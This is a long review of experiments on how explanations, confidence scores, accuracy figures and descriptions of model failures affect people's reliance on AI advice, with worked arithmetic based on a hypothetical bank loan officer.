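On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50, it made people accept fewer wrong answers and improved their accuracy. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a coloured line until it hits a wall is fairly quick. Writing the same route out as "left, up, right" was no better than giving the answer alone, because readers had to trace every step themselves.

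Making the error more obvious helped further. In a small test where the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

These experiments show that people do use an explanation when the benefit justifies the effort. But a route through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because it proves whether the answer is right and anyone can check it without knowing how the AI found it. A loan officer can confirm every reason given for a forecast and still not learn whether the applicant will default. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that explanations such as SHAP do not necessarily tell users whether a prediction is true.

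### Similar cases with known answers

Some explanations can reveal likely errors even when nobody can check the answer directly. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of explanation. One used LIME to show how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The other showed the two most similar cases from the model's training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

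The 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then judged the same cases again with the model's help, thinking aloud. They saw feature scores for eight cases and similar cases for the other eight. The model was wrong on three cases in each set of eight. The total numbers of correct decisions across the two tasks were as follows.

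| | With feature scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, before its help | 95 of 130 | 88 of 130 |
| Model right, after its help | 114 of 130 | 114 of 130 |
| Model wrong, before its help | 31 of 78 | 38 of 78 |
| Model wrong, after its help | 16 of 78 | 34 of 78 |

When the model was right, people were equally accurate with either kind of explanation. When it was wrong, people who saw feature scores lost about half of the correct decisions they had made alone, while those who saw similar cases lost only a few. With similar cases, people were about 71% accurate overall on both tasks, compared with 62.5% for the model and about 60% for participants working alone.

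Participants rejected the model's answer mainly because they had a strong view of their own, disagreed with how the model seemed to use a feature, or saw signs that the model was unreliable. The similar cases were especially good at providing such signs. In 23 of the 78 cases where the model was wrong, it had also been wrong about both similar cases. Participants got 20 of these 23 right, but only 14 of the other 55. In this small sample, whenever the model was wrong about both similar cases, its current prediction was also wrong.

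Feature scores rarely gave such a clear warning, and they could also distract people from their own judgement. One participant said the highlighted words made them "think less". Still, people did not clearly prefer the explanations that helped them. Ten preferred similar cases and eleven preferred feature scores, though seven of those eleven had done better with similar cases.

Nobody in the study saw the model's answer without an explanation, so the lost decisions in the feature-score column may come partly from seeing a wrong answer at all. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two explanations, but that comparison included only 26 people.

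The choice of examples also seems to matter. An earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for similar cases over feature scores. Chen and colleagues point out that the experiment used only examples the model had predicted correctly, so participants never saw the model fail.

### Which explanations misplace trust

Explanations do not always make overreliance worse. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* describes experiments in which people evaluated job applicants. In one, people made worse decisions with wrong advice than with right advice, and adding an explanation did not significantly change this gap. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance slightly compared with AI advice alone, and studies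 with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

Haag also found that the type of explanation made no significant difference. That need not contradict the results with similar cases, because "example-based" explanations can either include the model's mistakes or leave them out. It matters more whether the explanation looks different when the answer is wrong. If the reasons given for wrong answers are as plausible as those for right ones, they can make a person more willing to agree but cannot help her decide when to agree. An explanation can help if it contains a visible sign of the error, such as a route through a wall or two failed predictions for similar people, as long as the sign is easy to notice and the person has a reason to look.

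The bank from the first section could do this by showing its loan officer, for each applicant, two similar borrowers from its 1,000 test loans, with the model's forecast and the actual outcome for both. If the similar borrowers have the same type of employment as the applicant and the model's errors are independent, the officer would see at least one wrong forecast for 51% of self-employed applicants and about 10% of salaried ones. After a few dozen applications she would probably notice that the model is often wrong about the self-employed, but she still couldn't tell which of its forecasts for them to reject.

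## Trials of local explanations, whole-model views and confidence scores

A confidence score may warn of errors more clearly than a local explanation, which often looks much the same whether the model is right or wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested both in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Showing people confidence scores affected when they followed the model, but showing them local explanations had no visible effect on this. Neither made people's final decisions significantly more accurate.

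### Why better-placed trust did not improve accuracy

Participants predicted whether people in US census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Next to each fact was how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice rounds, each participant judged 40 cases, first making a prediction alone and then choosing whether to submit it or the model's prediction. They gained five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one.

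The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence cases were more common than usual. The model was right on 75% of these cases, and people working alone were right on 65%.

Half of the 72 participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. They followed the model much more often when its confidence was above 80%, even if they had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. Below 60%, they seemed to follow it slightly less often than participants who were not shown its confidence, who followed the model about equally often at every confidence level.

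This is how people should respond to a confidence score, so the lack of any gain in accuracy is puzzling at first. Some arithmetic helps to explain it. When a person and a model disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Suppose that at a given confidence level the model is right with probability *c* and the person with probability *h*. If people switch to the model's answer in a further share *s* of their disagreements, chosen without regard to who is right, team accuracy changes by

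$$\Delta = s\,(c - h)$$

If the model is 10 percentage points more accurate than a person, switching to its answer 20 points more often raises the person's accuracy by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The model's lead was smaller when its confidence was low, but people were still no more accurate than it was. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so they gained nothing by relying on their own judgement.

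Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a second model without marital status, the most important of the eight facts, and telling them that they had information the model lacked. This made little difference, perhaps because the second model was almost as accurate as the first.

The loan officer in the first section is in a better position because she is more accurate than the model on self-employed applicants, so she gains by keeping her own answers for them. A confidence score is therefore most useful to someone who is good at the cases the model often gets wrong.

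The test of local explanations was much smaller. Nine people saw a SHAP chart with each prediction, and the researchers compared them with people from the first experiment who had seen the prediction alone or with its confidence score. The nine followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. A test this small could have missed a moderate effect.

The charts didn't help, perhaps because readers had to add up the bars to see how confident the model was. When confidence was low, the positive and negative bars nearly cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people checked only whether the main reasons made sense. Marital status was often the main reason for predicting a high income, and it looked just as sensible when the prediction was close to a guess.

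### Feature contributions or rules

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared local explanations with "model-centric" ones, which are meant to describe the model's general logic. They reanalysed data from two of their earlier experiments, covering 146 participants who had decided on loan applications and 96 who had screened job candidates. All of them saw the model's prediction and its confidence, together with one of the two kinds of explanation.

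The first analysis covered 1,066 decisions in which the model was right. People were more accurate when the model was confident and when they had a local explanation. The published coefficients imply roughly these rates of correct decisions:

| | Low model confidence | High model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
| Local explanation | 59% | 81% |

Cau and Spano put the gain from local explanations at about 6%, somewhat less than the coefficients would imply. Either figure is hard to interpret, because accuracy on these cases just means agreeing with the model. The effect of showing confidence scores is also uncertain, because all participants saw them and because, as Zhang and colleagues found, cases on which a model is confident tend to be easier for people too.

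Cases where the model was wrong are more informative, but there were few of them. The second analysis used 133 decisions in which the model was both wrong and unsure. In these decisions, the effect of the explanation depended on *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, which participants had rated in a six-item questionnaire. Among people with a low need for cognition, overreliance was about 28% with a model-centric explanation and 11% with a local one. Among those with a high need for cognition, it was 17% with a model-centric explanation and 24% with a local one.

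Cau and Spano suggest that concrete reasons helped the less analytical participants resist a doubtful answer, while the more analytical ones used the same reasons to persuade themselves to accept it. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the 133 decisions were spread over four groups. The paper's percentages also don't match its own table, whose coefficients imply overreliance of 62% to 81% in the hiring task, although the pattern is in the same direction.

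*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports on all 288 participants in the loan experiment, who worked without AI, with predictions alone, or with one of four kinds of explanation. People with high and low need for cognition were about equally accurate, and explanations based on feature contributions did no better than the other kinds of help. These results are another reason not to choose explanations for loan officers by personality yet.

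Participants in that experiment said they gave most weight to the facts about the applicant, then to the explanation, and least to the information about the AI, which included its confidence. Yet they relied on the AI significantly more when its confidence was high.

A more basic problem is that the loan task did not really compare local and global explanations. Its model-centric explanations came from Anchor, a method that explains a single case by giving conditions under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. Newen and Müller's *Unsupervised DeepView* lists Anchor among the methods that explain single decisions. Only the job task, with 96 people, compared a local explanation with a summary of the whole model.

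### Drawing a map of a whole dataset

Newen and Müller's method, Unsupervised DeepView, covers a whole dataset. It draws a map on which each dot is one input, such as a photograph, and marks the inputs on which the model seems unreliable. A user can click a dot to see the original image.

*Targeted Visualization of the Backbone of Encoder LLMs* (2024) builds on an earlier method called DeepView, which first plots the data in two dimensions and lays a regular grid over the plot. DeepView then converts each grid point back into an input, runs the model on it, and colours the background to show which class the model predicts there and how certain it is.

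Unsupervised DeepView replaces the classes with two categories, certain and uncertain, and does not need the correct labels. It treats an image as uncertain if the model has low confidence in its prediction or if the image may be *adversarial*, meaning someone has altered it slightly to make the model fail. Models often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence, so a confidence score alone would miss them.

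To find such images, the software calculates the *local intrinsic dimensionality* (LID) of each one, a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and in more dimensions it multiplies them further. The software estimates LID from the distances to an image's nearest neighbours:

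$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

Here *k* is the number of neighbours and *rᵢ*(*x*) is the distance from image *x* to its *i*-th nearest neighbour, so *rₖ*(*x*) is the distance to the farthest. Newen and Müller used 20 neighbours. With only four, at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID would be about 1.7. At distances of 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it would be about 8.5, because no neighbour is close by and several are almost the same distance away. Adversarial images tend to have higher LIDs than normal ones.

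The software then combines each image with its LID and the model's uncertainty about it. It reduces the result to a position on the map using UMAP, a technique designed to keep close neighbours together. A clustering algorithm marks dots that do not fit in with the rest as uncertain. The software then colours the background, using darker blue where it estimates that the model is more certain.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) warns against reading much into distances across the whole UMAP map. Two groups of dots may be far apart without being especially different. Newen and Müller, however, write that UMAP is meant to preserve both local and global distances.

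In a test on photographs, 98% of the marked images were either misclassified or adversarial, as were 97% in a test on pictures of clothing. But Newen and Müller acknowledge that the method misses some uncertain images, and they don't report how many. A map with few marks could therefore mean either that the model is reliable or that the method has missed many of its problems.

### What people took from the map

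*Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025), a study led from TU Dortmund University, tested the map with 196 people. Participants imagined they ran a company and had to choose a system for recognising handwritten digits. They rated models on five qualities, including reliability and trustworthiness, from 1 to 6, with lower numbers meaning more trust.

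All participants first compared two models using only accuracy figures. The first model had 99% test accuracy and 80% validation accuracy, and the second had 95% and 90%. The researchers considered the second model better because very high test accuracy can mean that a model has memorised its examples. Participants agreed, giving the second model an average rating of 2.37, compared with 2.95 for the first.

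A group of 100 people then compared two more models, this time with maps and example images. The models had the same accuracy figures, so participants could tell them apart only by the maps and images. Participants trusted one significantly more than the other, with average ratings of 2.91 and 3.51. Newen and colleagues concluded that Unsupervised DeepView supports *trust calibration*, meaning that it helps people trust a model as much as they should.

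The result shows that people formed different opinions of the two models from what they saw, but the models differed in two ways, and either could explain why people trusted one more. The preferred model had far fewer uncertain points. Its labels also made more sense, since it marked badly written digits as uncertain, while the other model tended to mark the wrong images.

Of the 85 participants who said what they had relied on, 36 named the amount of uncertainty and 29 named the example images and their labels. Newen and colleagues interpret this split as a sign that a global view and individual examples work well together, but these accounts don't confirm that, because no group saw only one of the two.

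The distinction matters because a model with fewer uncertain points isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Suppose two models each misread 100 of 1,000 digits, and the software marks their uncertain images as follows:

| | Images marked uncertain | Errors among them | Error rate on the other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 9.3% |
| Model B | 150 | 90 | 1.2% |

Model A's map would look more reassuring, but Model B would be much safer to use, because its marks flag nine out of ten errors and a person could check the marked images by hand. Someone who went by the amount of uncertainty would choose A, while someone who looked closely at the examples might choose B. A new trial could test which cue people follow by adding a model with many sensible marks and one with few, badly placed marks.

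The map did not clearly improve on accuracy figures in other respects. People who had seen it were about as satisfied with their explanation as the 96 who had seen only the figures (p = 0.248). The difference was 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and the reported margin of error makes a difference above about 0.3 points unlikely. Ratings of trust in the explanation were also similar. Newen and colleagues describe the higher mistrust among people who saw the map as statistically significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the 0.05 threshold they had set.

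Some participants found the shades of blue in the background confusing, and others asked for a video or a simpler version for beginners. Participants gave ratings but didn't use the models to read digits, so the trial didn't test whether the map would help anyone decide which outputs to check.

### Different explanations for different questions

Local and global explanations may be hard to rank because people use them for different things. Radensky, Downey and colleagues studied this in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, using a system that recommends computer science papers. A local explanation listed two to four terms that had led to a particular recommendation. The global explanation listed the 80 terms that mattered most to the user's feed, and users could raise or lower the importance of each.

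Thirty researchers spent up to 15 minutes improving a feed on a topic they chose. Half tried each kind of explanation separately, and the other half used both together. Four people said that adjusting the global list helped them avoid an unintended bias towards particular authors or topics, and two said it taught them something about their own interests. Two others used local explanations to find out why an unexpected paper had appeared. The global list was more popular overall, as nine people forgot about the local explanations or rarely used them.

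People who had both kinds were more confident that they could explain how the system should change. However, the researchers compared the groups on many questions, which makes chance differences more likely. When they corrected for this, none of the differences remained significant.

A second study, also with 30 researchers, did not confirm the result. In it, Radensky and colleagues also tested whether explanations helped people spot irrelevant papers that the system had recommended and relevant ones that it would rank low, and found no significant difference in accuracy on either task. On one of the two topics, people with only the global list spotted the wrongly ranked papers faster than those with both explanations, but a follow-up with time limits did not confirm this. The different uses that people described are plausible, but the studies don't show that either explanation made anyone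 better at finding the system's mistakes.

People's preference for a global view can also be a poor guide to how well they understand it. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed 49 people explanations of a model that predicts heart disease. A local explanation gave the rule that applied to one patient, and a global one gave all the rules for predicting high risk. Participants then picked out the features that had influenced the prediction.

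| Explanation | Rated understandability (0 to 1) | Features misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Local, simple model | 0.71 | 7% |
| Local, complex model | 0.67 | 13% |
| Global, simple model | 0.72 | 19% |
| Global, complex model | 0.74 | 30% |

People rated the explanation that produced the most errors as the easiest to understand, though the ratings differed little. Sivaprasad and colleagues identified three groups: 11 people who strongly preferred local explanations, 16 who strongly preferred global ones and 22 who slightly preferred global ones. The comparison of errors is somewhat unfair to the global explanations, because a perfect score required participants to pick every feature in the whole model, rather than just the features in a single rule, as for a local explanation.

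### Combining explanations with uncertainty

If explanations and confidence scores do different jobs, it makes sense to show both. Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, tested this with 112 people and an updated version of Zhang and colleagues' income task. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second also saw the model's confidence. A third saw both of these plus the model's *recall* for each income class, which is the share of people in that class whom the model classifies correctly. A fourth saw all of this plus local and global SHAP charts.

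Participants judged 16 cases, before and after seeing the model's help. The model was right on 75% of the cases.

| What people saw | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Prediction and confidence | 74.1% | 78.5% |
| The above and recall | 77.6% | 79.9% |
| The above and explanations | 76.7% | 78.3% |

All four groups ended up at about the same level. Papantonis and Belle conclude that adding confidence to a prediction is enough to improve performance, because the group shown only predictions did not significantly outperform the model. But that group's final score was within 0.6 points of the score of the group that also saw confidence, and it had improved more.

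People benefited most from the model's help when they were unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, the group with explanations became about 5 points less accurate after seeing the model's help, possibly because explanations again led people to rely on the model too much.

Explanations did teach people something about the model. At the end, all participants answered nine questions about it without being told the answers. Of those who had seen explanations, 64% correctly identified the feature that had mattered most for a particular person, while none of the others did. They were also better at predicting the model's output and at saying which changes to a person's details would alter it. Chromik and colleagues' test of SHAP lacked this comparison between people who had seen explanations and people who hadn't. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of explanations,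 because people in that group had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts before taking part.

The explanations helped people learn more about how the model worked, but did not make them noticeably better at the two questions that asked whether a prediction was correct. Two questions are too few to rule out a small improvement, but accuracy on the main task also suggests there was none.

The recall figures had a more visible effect on behaviour. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, those who had seen recall treated its two possible predictions very differently:

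| Model's prediction | Switched to it, with confidence only | Switched to it, with confidence and recall |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 or less | 60% | 89% |
| More than $100,000 | 57% | 41% |

These percentages come from the few cases in which person and model disagreed, and Papantonis and Belle say the pattern needs further study. They interpret it as a benefit of showing people the model's recall, which indicated that the model was good at recognising lower earners (91%) and poor at recognising higher earners.

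But if the figures were recall, people may have drawn the wrong conclusion. Suppose the model correctly identifies 91 of 100 lower earners and 59 of 100 higher earners, for an overall accuracy of 75%. It then predicts a high income for 68 people and is right about 59 of them, or 87%. It predicts a lower income for 132 people and is right about 91 of them, or 69%. The lower-income predictions deserve more doubt because they include the 41 higher earners the model failed to identify.

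Consistent with this reading, people in the trial's explanation group were right 80% of the time when they switched to a prediction of more than $100,000. To decide whether to believe a prediction, a user needs to know how often predictions of that kind are correct, which recall does not measure.

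## Accuracy figures and descriptions of where a model fails

Few users see figures such as recall. If they know anything about a model's record, it is usually its overall accuracy on *held-out data*, the test cases that developers keep out of training. A statement about a group of inputs is more specific, for example that the bank's model is right for 70% of self-employed applicants. An overall figure can help people decide how much to rely on a model, and a group figure can also help them decide when to rely on it.

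### How a stated accuracy affects trust

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people use a model's overall accuracy figure. Participants predicted whether one person on each of 40 real speed dates would want to meet the other again. For each date, they read about both people, including the first person's ratings of the other's sincerity, intelligence and other qualities. They made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. After 20 dates, they saw their own accuracy so far and the model's.

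The first experiment had 1,994 online workers. Some received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters. The researchers had built four models with these accuracies, and all four made the same predictions for the 40 dates, 80% of which were correct. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the stated figure.

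Before the feedback screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had read 60%, 70% or no figure. After the screen, the stated accuracy mattered much less. It accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer in the first half and 1.4% in the second. Paying people 10 cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

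Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In one, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. This figure still affected how often people followed the model after they had seen it get all of the first 20 dates right, but had no detectable effect after they had seen it get only 55% right. In the other, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, a wider gap, and it affected how often people followed the model even after they had seen it do poorly. Observed accuracy also had a clear effect of its own, although everyone saw the same predictions in the second half.

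People who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate agreed with it more often after seeing it score only 80%. Yin and colleagues think they were comparing the model's accuracy with their own, since only 3.4% of participants had been at least as accurate as the model in the first half. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, but it fits most of the data. The exception was a model described as 90% accurate that got only 55% right. People who had done even worse did not follow it significantly more.

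Comparing the model's results with one's own is sensible, but 20 cases are a small sample. A model with 90% long-run accuracy has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer right, and a model with 70% accuracy has about a 24% chance of getting 16 or more right. Either model could therefore easily score 16. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model that happens to start badly.

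### What an overall figure leaves open

These experiments measured how often people followed the model, which does not show whether their decisions improved. Knowing a model's accuracy can help by keeping people from relying on a poor one. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to detect lies with advice from AI systems of different quality. Those who did not know the AI's accuracy relied on it more, but the extra reliance did not make their final judgements more accurate. Those who knew it relied on the AI less and so avoided some losses.

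A high accuracy figure may also make people less careful. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) labelled a model's accuracy as high or low, and explanations improved people's performance more when the label was low. The researchers suggest that people who saw the high label may have trusted the predictions too readily to examine the explanations.

A model with a good overall accuracy figure can also treat one group very poorly. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether adding seemingly detailed information, including accuracy statistics, could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. The researchers concluded that such details led people to give the model unjustified support.

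Even an honest overall figure may not hold where someone uses the model, because it depends on the mix of cases. The bank's 90% came from test loans of which a fifth went to self-employed borrowers. At a branch where 60% of applicants are self-employed, the same model would be right 80% of the time:

$$0.4 \times 95\% + 0.6 \times 70\% = 80\%$$

A loan officer at that branch would find the model less accurate than she expected, even though the model had not changed. The two group figures would still be correct, as long as the branch's applicants resembled the test borrowers in other ways.

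### Describing groups of inputs

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested whether figures for groups of inputs help people make decisions. They use *behaviour description* to mean a statement about how an AI performs on a group of inputs. It can give an error rate, such as how often a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails, or describe a pattern, such as a captioning system's tendency to caption mountain climbing as skiing. Unlike a local explanation, it covers what the model tends to do but not why.

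Developers can't always fix a failure they know about, because retraining a model to remove one problem often causes others, and the necessary data can be expensive or hard to find. In the meantime, a description of the failure can help users work around it. Cabrera and colleagues propose that the description should help people decide whether to override the model and what to answer instead. It should also be short enough to remember, and developers should describe only common or serious failures, because people start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

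In the study, 225 online workers in the United States each did one of three tasks. In one task, people decided whether a hotel review was genuine or written by someone who had never stayed there. In the other two, they sorted satellite images or photographs of birds into ten classes. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the AI's answers with behaviour descriptions. The researchers told everyone who saw the AI's answers that the AI was 90% accurate.

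Each participant judged 30 items. Twenty came from the whole dataset, and the AI was right on 19 of them. The other ten came from two groups on which it did badly.

| Task | First group (AI right on 2 of 5) | Second group (AI right on 1 of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Fewer than 50 words | More than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
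| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

People in the third condition saw a one-sentence description of the model's performance with each of these ten items. For reviews, it was similar to "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", and for images, it was similar to "the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time". The other 20 items had no description.

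The researchers simulated the AI by setting its answers in advance, so that everyone saw the same number of mistakes. They chose groups that real models often have trouble with, such as classes that an earlier image classifier had confused. The study therefore tests whether people can use a good description, but not whether developers can find one.

The simulated AI was also right on only 22 of the 30 items (73%), not the 90% that participants had read. This shouldn't bias the comparison between participants who used the AI, since it applied to all of them, but the difficult groups made up an unusually large share of the items, at one third. For an AI with these error rates to be 90% accurate overall, that share would have to be about 8%. Correcting the AI's mistakes on the difficult groups would then raise overall accuracy by only about a quarter as much.

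### Accuracy in the three tasks

On hotel reviews, people working alone were right 56% of the time, and those with the AI and descriptions did about 14 percentage points better. On birds, the gain was about 8 points. On satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions.

The bird task was the only one where people with the AI and descriptions did better than both the AI alone and people alone. On the review task, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer the AI gave.

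Cabrera and colleagues found that adding descriptions to the AI's answers made no significant difference to people's overall accuracy in any of the three tasks. The significant gains came from comparing people who had both the AI and descriptions with people who had neither. Their conclusion that descriptions can significantly improve the accuracy of people working with AI is therefore stronger than their overall results justify.

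### Correcting the model and relying on it more

The researchers expected people to use the descriptions to correct the AI's mistakes, and on woodpeckers they did. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, because they trusted the AI when it was wrong. People who also saw the description did significantly better than those who saw only the answers. The description seems to have undone the harm from trusting wrong answers by sending people back to their own judgement. Of the six groups of items with descriptions, woodpeckers were the only one where accuracy differed significantly between conditions.

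Unexpectedly, people who saw descriptions also seemed to rely on the AI more for the 20 ordinary reviews, which had no description. On these reviews, people who saw only the AI's answers were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and people who also saw descriptions were about 21 points more accurate than people working alone. The 21-point gain is roughly four more correct answers per person, almost all of their improvement across the 30 reviews.

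Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more reliable once people can see that its errors fall into a few predictable groups. People also have a logical reason to trust it more elsewhere, because a model that is 90% accurate overall and less accurate on some inputs must be more accurate on the rest. A loan officer who knows the model's overall accuracy (90%), its accuracy on self-employed applicants (70%) and the share of applicants who are self-employed can work out that it is 95% accurate on salaried ones. But this is only an average for the remaining cases, which may include another weak group that the developers have not found. A user who takes the absence of a warning as a good sign will be less likely to notice that group.

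The evidence for this second effect is weaker than for the first. On ordinary items, people who saw descriptions along with the AI's answers scored about 7 points higher on reviews and about 1 point higher on satellite images than people who saw only the answers. Neither of these differences was significant, nor was the difference on birds.

Descriptions did not noticeably change how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or how likely they were to use it again. The study found no sign that admitting to an accuracy of 20% on some inputs put users off, although it was too small to rule out a modest effect.

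The descriptions may also have helped people learn faster, though these analyses were exploratory. On reviews, participants who saw them improved by about 0.6 points with each review, or 18 points between the first and the last. On satellite images, participants who saw the descriptions began well ahead of people working alone, who had caught up by the end. People can also learn about failures from experience or from lessons. One participant who had seen only the AI's answers noticed that it often got the general kind of bird right but the species wrong, a rule that covers both the wrens and the woodpeckers.

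### Recognising the group

For a description to work, a user has to recognise that an input belongs to the group before she knows the right answer. This is easy for the two groups of reviews, since anyone can count words or exclamation marks. It is harder for the groups of images, because the researchers defined them by the correct answer. Their software had the correct labels, so it could display the description when an image showed a cloud or a glacier, but nobody would have those labels in ordinary use.

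Software could instead show the warning whenever the model answers "cloud" or "glacier", but those images are a different group. This group leaves out clouds that the model takes for something else and includes other images that the model takes for clouds. The developers would have to measure the model's accuracy on this group. The study's warnings also gave participants a hint, because the warnings appeared only when the right answer was one of the two classes.

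Some figures are given for groups that the user can't tell apart. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024), people judged statements about non-disclosure agreements with an AI's help. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 93% for statements that align with the agreement, 90% for statements the agreement does not discuss and 75% for statements that contradict it. The user is trying to find out which of these groups a statement belongs to, so she can't tell which figure applies. The recall figures in Papantonis and Belle's trial had the same problem.

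One solution is to let software find the relevant group for each case. One version of the AI in *Beyond Predictions* (2025) showed its "accuracy for similar individuals" beside every prediction, along with its overall accuracy of 80%. Users then don't have to recognise or remember any group, but they also don't learn a rule they could check against their own experience.

### When the difference is large enough to matter

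A group's error rate must also differ enough from the average to change what the user should do. Suppose a user has been accepting all of a model's answers and now decides to ignore them for one group. If the group makes up a share *g* of all cases, the model is right on a share *a* of the group and the user is right on a share *h* of it, team accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = g\,(h - a)$$

The loan officer's 3-point gain in the first section was 0.2 × (0.85 − 0.70), the self-employed share of loans multiplied by the difference between her accuracy on that group and the model's. The description of where the model fails improves her decisions within the group only if the model is less accurate there than she is. If the model were right on 87% of self-employed applicants, she would do better to keep accepting its forecasts, even though 87% is below its average of 90%. The gain also depends on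 how common the group is. If it made up 1% of loans, the same 15-point advantage would add only 0.15 points to team accuracy.

In all six of the study's groups, the AI's stated accuracy was 90%, but it was right only 40% or 20% of the time. The study doesn't show whether people would react to a smaller difference, such as an actual accuracy of 70%.

### What the user can do instead

The user's own accuracy, the last part of the formula, helps explain why descriptions made little difference for reviews. When people who are right only 56% of the time doubt the AI, their own judgment is not much help. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

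Yet they could have used these descriptions without any skill at spotting fake reviews. If there are only two possible answers and the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. The table shows what different strategies would have achieved, assuming people's unaided accuracy was 56% for every kind of review.

| Strategy | 20 ordinary reviews | 5 short reviews | 5 with exclamation marks | Total out of 30 |
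|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every AI answer | 19 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| Ignore the AI when a description appears | 19 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 24.6 |
| Reverse the AI's answer when a description appears | 19 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

Participants who saw descriptions averaged about 21 correct answers, fewer than any of these strategies. On the same assumption, they got about 15 of the ordinary reviews right, so they lost the most correct answers by overriding the AI where it was nearly always correct. In practice, a developer who found that a model was right on only 20% of some group of reviews could reverse its answers before anyone saw them. Users would then mostly face groups where the model is right more than half the time, and there they do need some ability of their own.

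If the AI confuses two woodpecker species 80% of the time, a participant can use the same strategy and pick the species the AI did not choose. Some may have done this, but people working alone also did better on woodpeckers than people who saw only the AI's answers, so many could probably tell the two species apart themselves.

The results on satellite images also suggest that, to help, a description has to draw attention to errors that users would otherwise miss. People were very good at this task, and the AI's accuracy on clouds, glaciers, meadows and golf courses was very low, so they had good reason to override it. But they could already see its mistakes, so the descriptions added little.

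It is less clear why the description of wrens had no significant effect. The AI was wrong about three of the five wrens, compared with four of the five woodpeckers, and people may have found the wrens harder to tell apart. The study may also have been too small to detect an effect. With about 23 usable participants in each condition, each judging five wrens, it could easily have missed a difference of less than about 15 points. The same applies to the other groups where it found no effect.

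### Written documentation

Developers can also publish group figures in a *model card*, a short document that accompanies a model and describes what it is for and how well it performs, including on different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. Yin and colleagues suggest that summaries of a model's training and test data could help users judge where its stated accuracy is likely to hold. A test of a related document offers some evidence that a short format helps. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) compared a card about an AI system's risks and benefits with a longer report, using 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. People did their tasks faster and better with the card. Developers gave the card an average usability score of 67 out of 100 and the report 59, while compliance experts gave them 69 and 58. These results don't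 show whether people would catch the AI system's mistakes.

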